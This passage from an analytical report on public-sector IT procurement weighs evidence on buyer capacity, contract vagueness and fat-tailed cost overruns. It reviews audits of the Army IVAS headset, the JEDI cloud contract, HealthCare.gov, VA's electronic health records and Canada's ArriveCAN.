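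Part of the difference could come from the kind of company each competition attracted, since firms new to defense work may prefer to propose their own ideas. Howell and colleagues present evidence that openness itself also matters. Among conventional topics, winning had a positive effect on innovation in the less specific ones.

This is good causal evidence against writing tight specifications for technology that officials do not yet understand, but it does not justify vague contracts. The Air Force left the competition's topic open, and a company that wins with its own idea can still sign a contract that names a product, a test and a delivery date. The benefits agency could likewise invite any proposal for reducing its backlog and then hold the winner to a 95 percent accuracy test. The awards were also small, and the Air Force can decline to fund the next stage if an idea fails. An agency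 that has moved its staff and data onto a new system cannot withdraw so easily.

Evidence on vague terms in large contracts is much weaker. In Warren and Huff's civilian data, final commitments on contracts that agencies later modified averaged about twice the initial amount for firm-fixed-price contracts and about eight times for contracts with other kinds of pricing. This difference may not measure the cost of loose terms, because agencies choose flexible pricing for work that is already uncertain. They also often fund such contracts in installments, so much of the growth may be money that officials always expected to spend.

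### A few very large overruns

The studies of staffing and competition estimate average effects, usually on modest contracts. Averages are a poor guide to large IT projects, because a few of these projects go wrong far more severely than the rest.

Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2013), in *Overspend?*, examined 1,355 public-sector IT projects that cost $130 million on average. The typical project had no cost overrun and took 24 percent longer than planned, but these figures don't show how large the worst overruns were. In an earlier sample, Flyvbjerg and Budzier, in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, found that one project in six was an extreme case, with an average cost overrun of 200 percent. Those projects alone would add about 33 percentage points to that sample's average overrun.

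Suppose 20 agencies, including the benefits agency, each buy a system with a budget of $10 million. Nineteen systems finish on budget, and the last one costs $110 million. The average overrun is 50 percent, although no single project's overrun is close to that. If each agency keeps a 50 percent reserve, 19 of them set aside $5 million they never need, and the last is still $95 million short. A shared reserve would cover the loss, but only if someone had predicted it, and an official who looked at the first 19 projects would have estimated the average overrun at zero.

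Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, studied 5,392 IT projects and found that their overruns follow a power law. Above some minimum size *m*, the share of overruns larger than *x* is:

*share larger than x = (m / x)^α*

The exponent α determines how quickly large overruns become rare. If α is 3, only one overrun in a thousand is more than ten times the minimum, but if α is 0.92, about one in eight is. Under a normal distribution, or bell curve, extreme cases are so rare that planners can almost ignore them, so a manager who assumes a bell curve will badly underestimate the chance of a disaster.

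When α is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite average. The average of past projects will not converge as more are added, because eventually a new project will be large enough to raise it again. Percival, in a blog post about research on several types of project, gives an exponent of 0.92 for IT. By that account, 18 percent of IT projects run more than 50 percent over budget, and the average overrun among them is 453 percent. These figures are second-hand and considerably worse than those from the earlier sample, so the exact exponent is less certain than the general shape of the distribution.

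A fat tail also limits what the research on buyer capacity can show. Better staff may cut overruns by 29 percent on contracts like those that Decarolis and colleagues studied, half of which were worth less than $87,000. That finding does not establish whether better staff would also prevent a single $100 million failure, which could cost more than all the savings on small contracts. The overrun data do not establish this either, because they show how often projects fail without identifying the causes.

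Overruns are also an incomplete measure of failure. A vague contract with a high ceiling can stay within budget even if the agency receives very little, because the supplier never promised anything definite.

### How strong the causal evidence is

The evidence is strongest for *weak buyer capacity* and can fairly be graded moderate to strong. Studies that used retirements, postponed retirements and deaths as instruments for staff capacity found that buyers with fewer or less capable staff did worse on outcomes as different as contract terminations and patents. Each instrument concerns the loss or retention of established employees, so the studies don't show how much an agency would gain from hiring beginners, or how long the gain would take to appear.

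The evidence on *single-vendor awards* is mixed. More bidders lower the initial price but can make complex work go worse, and a skilled negotiator can do fairly well with only one bidder. These results come from credible comparisons or detailed models. The evidence on lock-in after the award is weak. The Air Force awards and Greenstein's older work on mainframes both suggest that incumbents keep winning, but neither shows that incumbents overcharge.

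The case against *vague multiyear terms* has the weakest causal support. The best-designed study of specification supports leaving requirements open, although it covers small awards, not long contracts. Warren's results are consistent with busy officials leaving more gaps in their contracts, but Warren inferred those gaps from later modifications rather than measuring how precise the wording was. A direct test would compare precise and vague contracts for similar systems, ideally in both strong and weak offices. Without such a test, the prediction that vague terms do the most harm where the buyer is weak rests mainly on theory and records of individual purchases.

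## What auditors found in defense technology purchases

Purchasing data can show that a contract ran over budget or ended early, but seldom why. Auditors can often find out why, because they read an agency's files and question the officials who made the decisions. Two Pentagon purchases are especially well documented: an augmented-reality headset for soldiers and a cloud computing contract called JEDI.

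### What an audit can show

Auditors usually compare what officials did with a law, policy or contract, then look for the cause and the harm. In an audit of the benefits agency's claims software, for example, they might find that agency policy requires an acceptance test, that nobody ran one because the only engineer had left, and that the agency paid $3 million for a product that misroutes claims. Auditors send the agency a draft with recommendations and normally print its reply in the final report. The reply is worth reading because the agency has a strong reason to point out any mistakes the auditors made.

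Audits are good at establishing what happened in a failed purchase but weaker at explaining why, because auditors rarely examine similar purchases that went well. If most successful software purchases also skipped an acceptance test, the missing test would not explain the failure.

Auditors also tend to review programs that somebody has complained about. Two members of Congress asked for the review of JEDI after reports of favoritism, and a House subcommittee asked GAO to discuss waste in weapons programs. So failures are probably more common among audited programs than among all programs.

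Officials can follow every rule and still make a bad purchase, or break a rule without affecting the result. Auditors' estimates of the money at risk are usually forecasts, and may be based on a contract's maximum value.

### The Army headset

The Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS) is a goggle that overlays tactical information on a soldier's view. The Army gave Microsoft an OTA in November 2018 to develop it from the company's commercial HoloLens headset, according to Legis1, a website that follows Congress.

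The Army planned five rounds of prototypes with Microsoft rather than giving it a fixed specification. Soldiers would try each version in the field and answer surveys that would guide the next one. This is close to what contract theory recommends for a product that nobody yet understands. But in 2020 GAO called the initial 24-month schedule aggressive and noted that the headset depended on 15 critical technologies. The Army's research command considered them mature, but the Pentagon's research and engineering office rated the risk as high.

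The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (2022) then examined whether the Army was managing the program to meet soldiers' needs. Auditors interviewed officials in the program office and four other offices, and reviewed answers to 56 survey questions from the fourth soldier test, held in April 2021. The Inspector General redacted the detailed results from the published version and described them only as both positive and negative.

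The auditors found that user acceptance was a core metric for the program, but that officials had never set a minimum level for it. Officials at Army Futures Command took acceptance to mean a soldier "doing their job better and quicker" with the headset. The deputy program manager said the product description contained the requirements, but the auditors found no measurement of acceptance in it. They attributed the gap to Army policy, which did not require programs to define a minimum level of user acceptance. The Army could therefore keep surveying soldiers and changing the design without any survey result requiring it to stop.

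The auditors warned that the Army could waste up to $21.88 billion, the ceiling of its production agreement, on headsets that soldiers might not want to use. The Army planned to buy 121,500 of them. It had already signed the agreement when the inspector general launched the audit in 2021, as Roque (2022) reported for the defense publication Janes.

The inspector general made three recommendations, and all of them were still unresolved when the report came out in April 2022:

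| Recommendation | Army's reply | Inspector general's response |
|---|---|---|
| Require Army programs to define suitable levels of user acceptance | Disagreed, because existing rules cover user input and a general measure could make programs less adaptable | Each program could set its own level |
| Set levels for the headset before the next soldier test | Agreed in part, but wanted to "explain" the measures instead of defining them | The levels must be specific and measurable |
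| Check that the headset meets those levels before production | Agreed | Impossible until the levels exist |

The Army also objected to the warning itself. It said the $21.88 billion figure was misleading because it was a ten-year ceiling that included possible sales to other services and foreign militaries. FedScoop's *Army's futuristic IVAS headset could be a waste of $22B* reported that the Army called the claim "inflammatory." Defense Daily's *Army Senior Leaders 'Didn't Fully Agree' With DoD IG's Findings On IVAS* reported that Army Secretary Christine Wormuth told senators she was "pretty comfortable" with the program's status.

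The Army's best argument was that soldiers often dislike new equipment at first. It cited night-vision goggles, machine guns and the vehicles that replaced horses, and added that tired soldiers in bad weather give worse ratings. These are good reasons to test soldiers after proper training and to set the minimum rating carefully, but weaker reasons for having no minimum, especially since program officials told the auditors that soldiers would not use a headset they did not love.

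GAO's June report on waste, *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), found that the Army's IVAS headset program had delivered no operational capability after eight years, three acquisition efforts and an estimated $1.8 billion. Nearly 10,000 headsets of the first two versions did not meet soldiers' needs and will go into storage, although the Army may use some for testing. The $1.8 billion, which includes all development costs, comes to about $180,000 per stored headset. GAO's later annual assessment found none of the three versions ready for fielding, according to Army Times' *US Army will mothball 10,000 sets of clunky IVAS goggles, report reveals* (2026).

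According to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), the Army has since moved the contract from Microsoft to Anduril, which makes autonomous military systems. The Army also plans a prototyping program with similar aims, called Soldier Borne Mission Command.

Both sides of the 2022 dispute were partly right. The eventual cost was about 8 percent of the ceiling, so the headline warning greatly exaggerated the likely loss. But the auditors were right that the Army risked buying headsets soldiers could not use. The Army limited the damage by never ordering most of the headsets it had planned to buy. Congress may have helped by putting $350 million of purchasing money on hold until the headset went through operational testing.

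It is less clear that the missing standard caused the failure. Malone (2026), in *Statement of Ms. Carmen Malone, Assistant Inspector General for Audit*, told Congress that the Army's rapidly changing requirements pushed the program toward immature technologies, which led to redesigns, delays and higher costs. A minimum acceptance score would not have made those technologies work, though it might have stopped the Army from producing thousands of headsets before the technology was ready.

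GAO recommends repeated design and testing to reduce waste in weapons programs. The companies it studied reassess each product at least every six months and hold back most of the money until they have validated a basic version that customers would value. The headset program had repeated testing but no agreed score for deciding whether to continue.

### The JEDI cloud contract

The Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract was meant to give the whole Pentagon access to cloud computing, in which customers rent storage, computing power and software over the internet. In July 2018 the Pentagon asked companies to bid for a single contract worth up to $10 billion over as many as ten years. It initially committed to only two years and at least $1 million in orders.

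The FAR sets a preference for multiple awards on a contract of this kind but forbids them under certain conditions. The contracting officer cited three of these: a single supplier would offer better terms, several contracts would cost too much to administer, and multiple awards were not in the government's interest. For the third, the officer argued that connecting several clouds by hand would risk errors and security gaps.

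The contracting officer estimated that the administrative cost of awarding an order would be $127,851.84 with several suppliers and $2,595.71 with one. The officer calculated that a single award would save more than $500 million, based on 4,032 orders a year for ten years. But those figures give a saving of $505 million in one year and about $5 billion in ten, so either the number of orders covered the whole decade or the stated saving was far too low. When auditors asked for the supporting analysis, the contracting officer provided none and said the estimates came from the team's professional experience.

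*Weak buyer capacity* was another reason for choosing one supplier. An official from the Defense Digital Service, the Pentagon technology team that helped start the project, told the auditors that the department's workforce lacked the skills to configure and secure cloud services. The department planned to learn on one cloud first, as the CIA had done when it started with a single supplier in 2014. The CIA announced a multi-supplier successor in 2019, and the official said the agency had the staff to manage several clouds by then.

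This plan was reasonable but risky, because a department that doesn't yet understand cloud computing is poorly placed to negotiate with its main cloud supplier, and it may have moved most of its systems by the time it learns. Under JEDI, the department planned to move 80 percent of its applications.

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Report on the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) Cloud Procurement* (2020) drew on more than 80 interviews and about 31 gigabytes of email. Its conclusions were narrower than either side in the dispute might have liked:

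| Issue | Inspector general's conclusion |
|---|---|
| Choice of a single supplier | Reasonable and consistent with the law |
| Technical requirements for bidders | Reasonable and not too restrictive |
| Process for choosing the winner | Followed the rules |
| Whether Microsoft should have won | Not assessed |
| White House influence | Full extent unknown, but evaluators reported no pressure |
| Analysis behind key decisions | A concern, because officials had no supporting records, although the rules did not require any |
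| Handling of bidders' secrets | Improper, because officials sent Amazon confidential information about Microsoft's bid |
| Ethics | Two officials broke the rules, but neither affected the award |

Records were lacking for the decision to use one supplier as well as for the cost estimates. Witnesses disagreed about who had made the decision, and the auditors could not settle the question. The acquisition chief, Ellen Lord, signed the formal approval after oral advice from a Pentagon lawyer, and neither had any other document to support it.

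Within an hour of the award, officials emailed Amazon that it had lost and attached 13 unredacted reports on Microsoft's proposal. The day before, a contract specialist had warned that a related set of documents needed heavier redaction, and the contracting officer had told the specialist to defer to a lawyer.

In one of the two ethics cases, Deap Ubhi, a product manager, worked on early market research for JEDI while negotiating a job with Amazon, and lied about it. In the other, Stacy Cummings, a senior acquisition official, took part in meetings about the contract while owning between $15,001 and $50,000 of Microsoft stock.

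The auditors could not fully investigate the White House's role because Pentagon lawyers, citing presidential privilege, told several witnesses not to answer questions about it. The Department of Defense nonetheless called the process fair and lawful in its *Statement on the DOD IG Report on JEDI Cloud Procurement*, and said the report should end "corporate-driven attacks" on its staff. The responsible officials had not replied to the draft report's recommendations, including one for written analysis supporting major decisions on contracts above $112 million.

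Oracle had already challenged the plan in court before the award. In July 2019 the Court of Federal Claims accepted the contracting officer's reasons for using one supplier but found a flaw in Lord's approval. Lord had relied on an exception for contracts that set fixed prices for specific tasks, but JEDI also let the supplier add new services later. The court reasoned that the contract could not have set prices for services that did not yet exist. Oracle still lost because it could not meet one of the minimum technical requirements. GAO had found no violation, and the inspector general also accepted the Pentagon's reading of the law.

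The Pentagon chose Microsoft in October 2019, and Amazon sued. In February 2020 the court stopped work on the contract because Amazon was likely to show that officials had misjudged part of Microsoft's proposal in one of the pricing scenarios. The ruling was consistent with the inspector general's findings, because the inspector general had checked whether officials followed the process but not whether they judged the bids correctly.

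The Pentagon canceled JEDI in July 2021, with the lawsuit unresolved, and said the contract no longer met its needs. The case shows that a very large single award gives the losers a strong reason to sue. Under a contract with several winners, Amazon and Microsoft could both have started work while Oracle argued its case. Because JEDI was canceled, it provides no evidence about how a single cloud supplier would have performed or what it would have charged at renewal.

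### Several suppliers and continuing lock-in

The replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), went to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in 2022, with a shared ceiling of $9 billion. The Navy's cloud office gave each of the four companies an order in June 2026, according to *Navy's Neptune Awards Four JWCC Cloud Task Orders* (Smith, 2026).

Individual offices can still become dependent on a single cloud vendor. Washington Technology's *Navy awards Microsoft sole-source cloud contract, admits vendor lock-in risk* (2025) describes a three-year order from the command that builds and maintains Navy ships. A small business, G2OPs, had won the earlier contract in a 2021 competition and used Microsoft's cloud to provide the service. By 2025 the command believed that moving to another cloud would require re-engineering the system from scratch. It awarded the new work to Microsoft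 without competition and acknowledged the risk of lock-in.

The Navy had three other approved suppliers, but nobody had kept the system ready to run on their products, so the command faced the switching cost that Farrell and Klemperer describe. The Navy redacted the price, so outsiders cannot tell whether Microsoft charged more because the command could not easily switch suppliers.

The Pentagon's information systems agency planned to bring in cloud providers beyond the original four, according to Wakeman (2026) in *Pentagon to solicit entrants for next giant cloud-service contract vehicle*. By September, it had requested offers for a follow-on contract worth up to $21.6 billion, Edwards (2026) reports in *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B JWCC UCM Core Cloud IDIQ*.

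In July 2026 the Department of War combined its existing Oracle licenses in a ten-year, $7 billion award made directly to Oracle (Collins, 2026, *Oracle awarded 10-year $7 billion Pentagon deal to supply Department of War*). The department expects to save $441 million, or about 6 percent. That may be a good price for software it would have kept anyway, but a ten-year deal also gives it less reason to prepare an alternative.

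### How often sole-source awards break the rules

A series of audits from the 2010s gives a better idea of how common unjustified sole-source awards are than individual cases like JEDI and the Navy's order. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *DoD Information Technology Contracts Awarded Without Competition Were Generally Justified* (2015) summarized a review of 232 out of 602 contracts. The reviewed contracts were worth $1.4 billion, including options.

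Officials had failed to justify five of the 232 properly, or about 2 percent. Those five were worth $234.3 million, about 17 percent of the total value. The largest, at $151 million, was a sole-source contract at the Pentagon's information systems agency, to which the contracting officer had added equipment for customers' convenience. Three were Army contracts that extended work a contracting officer had moved years earlier from several suppliers to sole-source awards. The last was a year-end Army purchase with too little information in its justification, a small example of the September rush that Liebman and Mahoney measured.

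The auditors did not choose the contracts at random, so these rates may not hold for the other 370. They also found that officials in the Army, the Air Force and the information systems agency generally broke the rules on publishing notices of planned purchases. That weakens the reassuring result, because a claim that only one company can do the work is easier to defend if other companies never hear about the planned purchase.

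In a more recent audit with a similar result, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2024) reviewed 13 Army contracts in support of Ukraine, worth $1.3 billion, and found that officials were justified in awarding them without competition. These audits suggest that most sole-source awards comply with the rules. They don't show whether the government got a good price or could have kept a second supplier available.

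A new audit may provide better evidence on cloud computing. In January 2026 the same watchdog, now called the DoW Office of Inspector General, announced its *Audit of the DoD's Sole Source Awards for Cloud Computing* (2026), which a Senate report on the annual defense policy bill required. No results had appeared by early December. The audit's value will depend on whether the auditors examine prices and switching costs as well as paperwork.

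Officials can also use emergency powers to speed up purchases. A November 2026 audit found that the Army had misused a special emergency authority for billions of dollars of purchases over two years (Seck, 2026, *Army misused emergency contracts for billions in purchases, IG finds*). The 2015 audits would not have caught this kind of problem, because they tested whether officials had justified the lack of competition.

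### Missing records and weak monitoring

Auditors have repeatedly found that the Pentagon cannot fully list what it has bought. When the inspector general looked for a comprehensive list of its cloud contracts, there was none, according to Aviation Week's *IG Faults Pentagon Cloud Computing Service Contracts*. The Government Accountability Office checked the Pentagon's records of other transaction agreements (OTAs) and found that about 85 percent of the follow-on production labels it examined were wrong.

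Labels like these are the obvious way to find out how many OTA prototypes lead to useful products. Because so many of the labels are wrong, Congress and the Pentagon can't easily tell whether the headset's failure was unusual or typical. The poor records are not evidence that OTAs usually fail, since successes may be just as hard to find.

The Pentagon also struggles to manage suppliers it cannot replace. GAO found that the Pentagon had no comprehensive strategy for problems with sole-source contracts and rights to technical data, according to Defense Daily. The review covered ships and aircraft, including the F-35 fighter, but a software buyer without data rights would face the same difficulty.

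A clear contract does little if nobody enforces it. Malone told Congress that the Pentagon paid $1.7 billion under an F-35 maintenance contract for work that did not meet the services' readiness requirements. The aircraft were available only 50 percent of the time in fiscal 2024. Malone called for documented surveillance of suppliers and consistent enforcement, which depend heavily on contracting officer's representatives. The testimony did not separate representatives' mistakes from those of program managers and contracting officers, so it cannot be used to work out the representatives' error rate.

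Incentive payments can fail too. GAO reported that the F-35's makers could deliver an aircraft up to 60 days late and still earn part of a fee meant to reward on-time delivery. Officials could measure lateness exactly, but they had set the standard too low.

GAO keeps a High-Risk List of federal activities that are especially vulnerable to waste, fraud, abuse or mismanagement. The list has included weapons buying since 1990 and defense contract management since 1992. GAO judges each activity as a whole, so the list does not show what share of contracts fail. Still, both activities have been listed for more than three decades, which suggests that a few bad managers did not cause the problems.

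GAO attributes much of the waste to budget rules and culture. Programs must secure long-term funding before officials know whether the idea will work, and managers who spend slowly risk losing money to another program. Managers therefore sign large development contracts early and are reluctant to stop the work. The closest parallel to a large civilian software project is OCX, a new ground control system for GPS satellites. The Space Force canceled it in April 2026, after more than 13 years and $7 billion, because it doubted the system would deliver enough in time. It plans to upgrade the old system instead.

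This explanation is plausible and fits the headset and OCX well. But GAO chose its examples to illustrate waste, and programs that succeeded presumably had the same budget rules. The rules may make failure more likely without explaining why particular programs fail.

In 2022, 2023 and 2024, GAO made recommendations on repeated design and testing, and the Pentagon has so far carried out almost none of them. In November 2025, the Secretary of Defense ordered an overhaul of weapons buying meant to speed up deliveries and give officials more flexibility. In June 2026, GAO considered it too early to see any results.

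## What auditors found in civilian IT projects

Civilian agencies have had many of the same problems as the Pentagon, even with fairly ordinary software. Auditors have closely examined three projects: HealthCare.gov, the US website for buying health insurance; a new health-record system for US veterans; and ArriveCAN, an app for travelers entering Canada. All three were known to have problems before the most critical audits appeared, so they do not show how often such projects fail.

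### HealthCare.gov

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required an insurance marketplace in every state by January 2014. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), had to build one for states that did not build their own. HHS decided to open it on October 1, 2013.

CMS ordered the main system from CGI Federal in September 2011 and initially committed $55.7 million. Sixteen companies could compete for the order under an existing contract, but only four did, and CMS found only CGI's proposal technically acceptable. According to GAO's *Healthcare.gov* (2014), CMS placed the order before it knew how many states would use the system or how many people would enroll, and before it had finished the regulations that the software would have to apply.

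CMS used a cost-plus-fixed-fee order. GAO thought this might have been reasonable given the uncertainty, which is consistent with Bajari and Tadelis's model, but that it required closer oversight.

CMS did not provide the closer oversight. The HHS inspector general interviewed 86 officials, staff and contractors and concluded that the most critical failure was the lack of a clear leader (HHS OIG, 2017). Policy, technical and contracting staff worked in separate parts of CMS. In the office that set marketplace policy, as many as two-thirds of the director and deputy positions were vacant at some point, and seven people held one director's job in about five years. Contractors who asked the contracting officer, the contracting officer's representative and the technical task leader the same question could get different answers.

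This confusion led program staff to order extra work from suppliers without the authority to do so. GAO found about 40 such cases, which cost more than $30 million in total. Neither the contracting officer nor the representative knew. A newly assigned representative discovered the overrun in November 2012, after noticing that CGI's monthly reports did not show how quickly it was spending money. CMS decided that the work had been necessary and paid for it.

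CMS also received 18 detailed written warnings between July 2011 and July 2013. One consultant's reports went only to technical staff, and another's only to senior officials. In August 2013 the contracting officer sent CGI a letter threatening to withhold its fee, then withdrew the letter a day later because the chief operating officer of CMS preferred a different approach. CMS had postponed the final readiness review from March to September. It held only part of that review and launched the site without verifying that it met its performance requirements.

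On its first day HealthCare.gov had 250,000 simultaneous users, five times the number planned for, and only six people managed to apply and choose an insurance plan. By February 2014 the money committed to CGI's order had grown to more than $209 million. The estimated value of the six main contracts rose from $464 million to $824 million, although part of that increase paid for added work.

The fee gave CMS little leverage over CGI, although CGI did lose the work that followed. Officials believed they could refuse only the part linked to fixing defects, and they had trouble separating that work from the rest. They withheld about $267,000, or 2 percent of the $12.5 million they paid. As CMS added money to the order, it negotiated the fee up from about $3.4 million to $13.2 million. The fee was about 6 percent of the committed money both before and after the increase, much like the percentage-of-cost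 fees that the rules forbid.

### How CMS repaired the website

Three weeks after the launch, HHS put a new manager in charge. Engineers from technology companies joined the project, and CMS hired QSSI, one of its existing suppliers, to coordinate the separate parts. Government staff and contractors worked as one team. The board that approved changes, which had often canceled its meetings, began to meet daily. The team fixed the existing code instead of starting over. The site worked 42 percent of the time in early November and more than 90 percent by the end of the month. By the end of the first enrollment period, 5.4 million people had chosen a plan.

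CGI's original order stayed in force throughout these two months, and its staff did much of the work. The recovery therefore suggests that leadership and stable requirements mattered more than the type of contract. The cost-plus terms may even have helped, because CMS could redirect CGI's staff without first agreeing on a price for each repair. But the rescue team also had advantages that few projects get, including White House attention and permission to postpone features such as the marketplace for small businesses.

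Clear requirements partly explain why another part of the project went better than CGI's work. In September 2011 CMS also hired QSSI, on the same cost-plus-fixed-fee terms, to build a data hub that checks applicants' details against other agencies' records. CMS had already made a prototype and could give QSSI a clear technical framework. The hub generally worked at launch, though its cost nearly tripled, from $29.9 million to $84.5 million. It was also a simpler system than CGI's, and QSSI, unlike CGI, hired enough specialists in an unfamiliar database that both companies had to use.

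QSSI did worse on the system for creating accounts, which it also supplied but had worse information about. That system became the first bottleneck on launch day. QSSI said it had not known that every visitor would have to pass through the system, so it had planned for too few users.

CMS replaced CGI with Accenture in January 2014, without full competition and again before it had settled all the requirements. CMS estimated that the one-year contract would cost $91 million, but it had committed more than $175 million by June. HHS attributed the increase to new requirements rather than overruns, but GAO pointed out that CMS had needed another $30 million to complete the original work.

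HHS agreed with four of GAO's five recommendations and partly agreed with the fifth, to assess why costs kept growing. CMS also accepted the inspector general's advice on applying the lessons of the recovery. CGI denied that it had failed to meet its requirements and blamed CMS's late decisions. Some CMS technical staff argued that the project's deadline and complexity would have made it difficult for anyone.

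The problems went beyond CGI's order. Healthcare Dive reported that the inspector general also audited 20 marketplace contracts worth $605 million and found unauthorized costs, undocumented decisions and supplier problems that CMS had not always noticed.

### Health records for veterans

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) cares for more than 9 million veterans. Its health-record system, VistA, is over 30 years old, and three attempts to modernize it since 2001 have failed. In June 2017 the VA Secretary chose a commercial product from Cerner without competition, because the Pentagon was already installing it and VA wanted military and veterans' records in one system. VA signed a contract in May 2018 with a $10 billion ceiling and a term of up to ten years. Oracle bought Cerner in 2022.

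Choosing Cerner for the sake of shared records was sensible, but it left VA with no competing bid and no other supplier that already knew its needs. VA's inspector general reported in 2021 that the department had also underestimated the program's cost by leaving out roughly $5 billion in upgrades to buildings and IT equipment.

Later spending shows that the contract price is a poor guide to the total cost of such a program. VA committed $13.84 billion to the program through March 2025, but only $5.85 billion of that was for the supplier's contract, according to Harris (2026), *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*, GAO's September testimony to Congress. The rest went to items such as IT infrastructure, program management and work by VA's own health service.

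Unlike CMS, VA had a dedicated office to run the program. But GAO found in 2020 that the office did not always involve the right hospital staff in decisions about setting up the system. VA later set aside plans for an independent assessment of whether the system suited its users, and had not revived them by August 2026.

The system first went live in October 2020 at a hospital in Spokane, Washington. In February 2021, GAO recommended that VA postpone further launches until it had dealt with the serious faults found in testing. VA agreed, and the system launched at later sites without faults that serious. But testing did not catch everything. In July 2022, VA's inspector general reported that the system had sent more than 11,000 medical orders to a queue that clinicians did not know about, and that VA's own reviewers had linked this to nearly 150 cases of patient harm.

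After launches at four more sites in 2022, VA stopped the rollout in April 2023, except at one hospital it shares with the Pentagon. *VA watchdog lists EHR modernization as a major management challenge* (2026) quotes VA's inspector general as saying that the first five sites had suffered 360 major incidents, including outages and severe slowdowns. The inspector general attributed VA's poor control over these incidents mainly to "the way the original May 2018 contract was written." No other audit of these civilian projects links a failure so directly to a contract's wording.

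VA renegotiated the contract in May 2023, replacing a five-year term with five one-year terms and securing larger credits from Oracle for poor performance. VA was in a fairly strong position because nearly all its hospitals still used VistA and it could wait.

### The position in late 2026

VA resumed the rollout in April 2026 and reached 13 sites that year, according to GAO's November testimony, *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*. Six sites already had the system, bringing the total to 19 of about 170. VA plans to add 26 more in 2027, as EconoTimes' *VA Plans 26 EHR Deployments in 2027 as GAO Flags Scheduling Gaps* (2026) reported. To finish by 2031, it would then have to add about 31 sites a year, more than twice as many as in 2026.

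In August 2026 VA raised the contract's ceiling from $10 billion to $27 billion. In its contracting documents, VA attributed the increase to unexpected complexity and extensive changes for individual sites (Will, 2026, *Inside the bipartisan backlash to the $27 billion VA-Oracle EHRM contract*). Many members of Congress had not known about the increase in advance. VA had also asked to extend the contract through 2031 (Graham, 2026, *VA seeks to extend its Oracle health record contract through 2031*). The old contract would have ended in May 2028, and officials had already said finishing by then was "impossible", MeriTalk reported.

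Oracle told senators in 2022 that it would pay for "performance or workflow" problems that pushed costs above the original $10 billion. At a 2026 hearing, VA Deputy Secretary Paul Lawrence knew of the promise but could not explain how it had affected the negotiations, according to *VA Said Electronic Health Record Modernization Would Cost $10 Billion*, an article by the Military Officers Association of America. The House Veterans' Affairs Committee voted unanimously to subpoena Oracle.

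One would expect a larger ceiling from a supplier that knows its customer is unlikely to leave. The increase does not prove that Oracle is overcharging, because the new ceiling also covers more years and many more sites, and VA has not explained how it negotiated the figure.

Estimates of the whole program's cost vary. In 2022 the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organization, put it at $49.8 billion, including 15 years of operation. In 2026 Lawrence put it at about $48 billion. *VA raised Oracle’s contract cap to $27B* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that VA's estimate had reached $56.5 billion by November and that GAO was still waiting for the records behind it. Until GAO sees those records, outsiders cannot tell whether the higher figure reflects rising costs or a wider definition of the program.

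VA agreed with all 18 recommendations that GAO made between 2020 and 2025. It had not fully carried out 16 of them in December 2025, 14 in August 2026 and 11 in November 2026, so its progress has sped up. But Graham (2026) reports in *VA physicians’ and dentists’ association urges pause in new health record system* that the association wants VA to pause the system again for independent reviews of patient safety.

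The Pentagon finished installing its version of the same product in March 2024, which suggests the software can work in a very large health system. But the two departments set it up differently and have different patients, so the comparison does not show that VA's management caused all of the department's problems.

### ArriveCAN

Canada launched ArriveCAN in April 2020 to collect travelers' contact and health details during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Canada Border Services Agency built the app for the Public Health Agency of Canada, largely with outside contractors. In April 2020 the border agency also gave a contract without competitive bidding to GC Strategies, a two-person company that supplied subcontractors to do IT work.

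In February 2024 the Auditor General of Canada reported that the border agency had little documentation of why it chose GC Strategies and no evidence that the company had submitted a proposal. The contracts often lacked clear deliverables or did not state the qualifications workers needed. GC Strategies later helped write requirements for a competitive contract worth 25 million Canadian dollars, which it won.

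The two agencies had no formal agreement on their roles until July 2021, and neither set a budget for the project. Canada's central purchasing department had questioned the border agency's use of non-competitive contracts, but the awards went ahead.

The border agency released 177 versions of the ArriveCAN app, often with little or no record of testing. A June 2022 release mistakenly sent about 10,000 travelers instructions to quarantine. The Auditor General estimated the total cost at 59.5 million Canadian dollars but could not determine the exact figure because the financial records were so poor. About 18 percent of the invoices that auditors tested lacked enough supporting documents to show whether the work was for ArriveCAN. Outside workers cost an average of 1,090 dollars a day, compared with 675 dollars for equivalent government staff.

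The emergency in April 2020 was a good reason to hire a supplier quickly, but it does not explain missing time sheets two years later. The agencies accepted the findings, and the border agency set up a committee of senior officials to review its contracts.

A follow-up audit in June 2025 makes the pandemic an even weaker excuse, because many of the purchases it covered had nothing to do with the border or the pandemic. The Auditor General examined 106 contracts that 31 federal organizations had awarded to GC Strategies from April 2015 to March 2024. The contracts were worth about 92.7 million Canadian dollars, of which the government had paid 64.5 million. In nearly half of the contracts that auditors examined, officials had little or no evidence that they had received everything they paid for. But the audit covered a single, notorious supplier, so it does not show how well Canadian agencies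 manage their other contracts.

The Auditor General made no recommendations in 2025, reasoning that the existing rules were adequate and officials needed to follow them. Four days before the report came out, the government barred GC Strategies from federal contracts for seven years.

### Digital skills across the UK government

In January 2025, the UK's National Audit Office reported on how the government deals with technology suppliers, drawing on its earlier audits of digital programs and on new interviews. Central government spends at least £14 billion a year on digital purchases, but the auditors found it had too few people who understood both technology and contracts. Departments often brought in digital specialists too late to influence a purchase, and they signed contracts before they understood how complex the work would be.

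This suggests that contract terms can be vague because the buyer lacks capacity. An official who does not understand an old computer system cannot specify what its replacement must do, and the supplier may discover the missing requirements only after signing. The auditors also found that general purchasing guidance did not address the difficulties of digital projects well. Following the rules more closely, as Canada's Auditor General advised, would not solve that problem.

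The National Audit Office warned that some cloud suppliers are so large that individual departments have little bargaining power. It recommended a government-wide approach to major suppliers and a plan to improve digital skills. In its own review of digital services, published the same month, the government acknowledged many of the same weaknesses. Ministers announced a new center of expertise for digital purchasing. The auditors identified a plausible common cause of failed projects but did not measure how much projects would improve with more skilled buyers.

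### Contracts, deadlines and management

| | HealthCare.gov | Veterans' health records | ArriveCAN |
|---|---|---|---|
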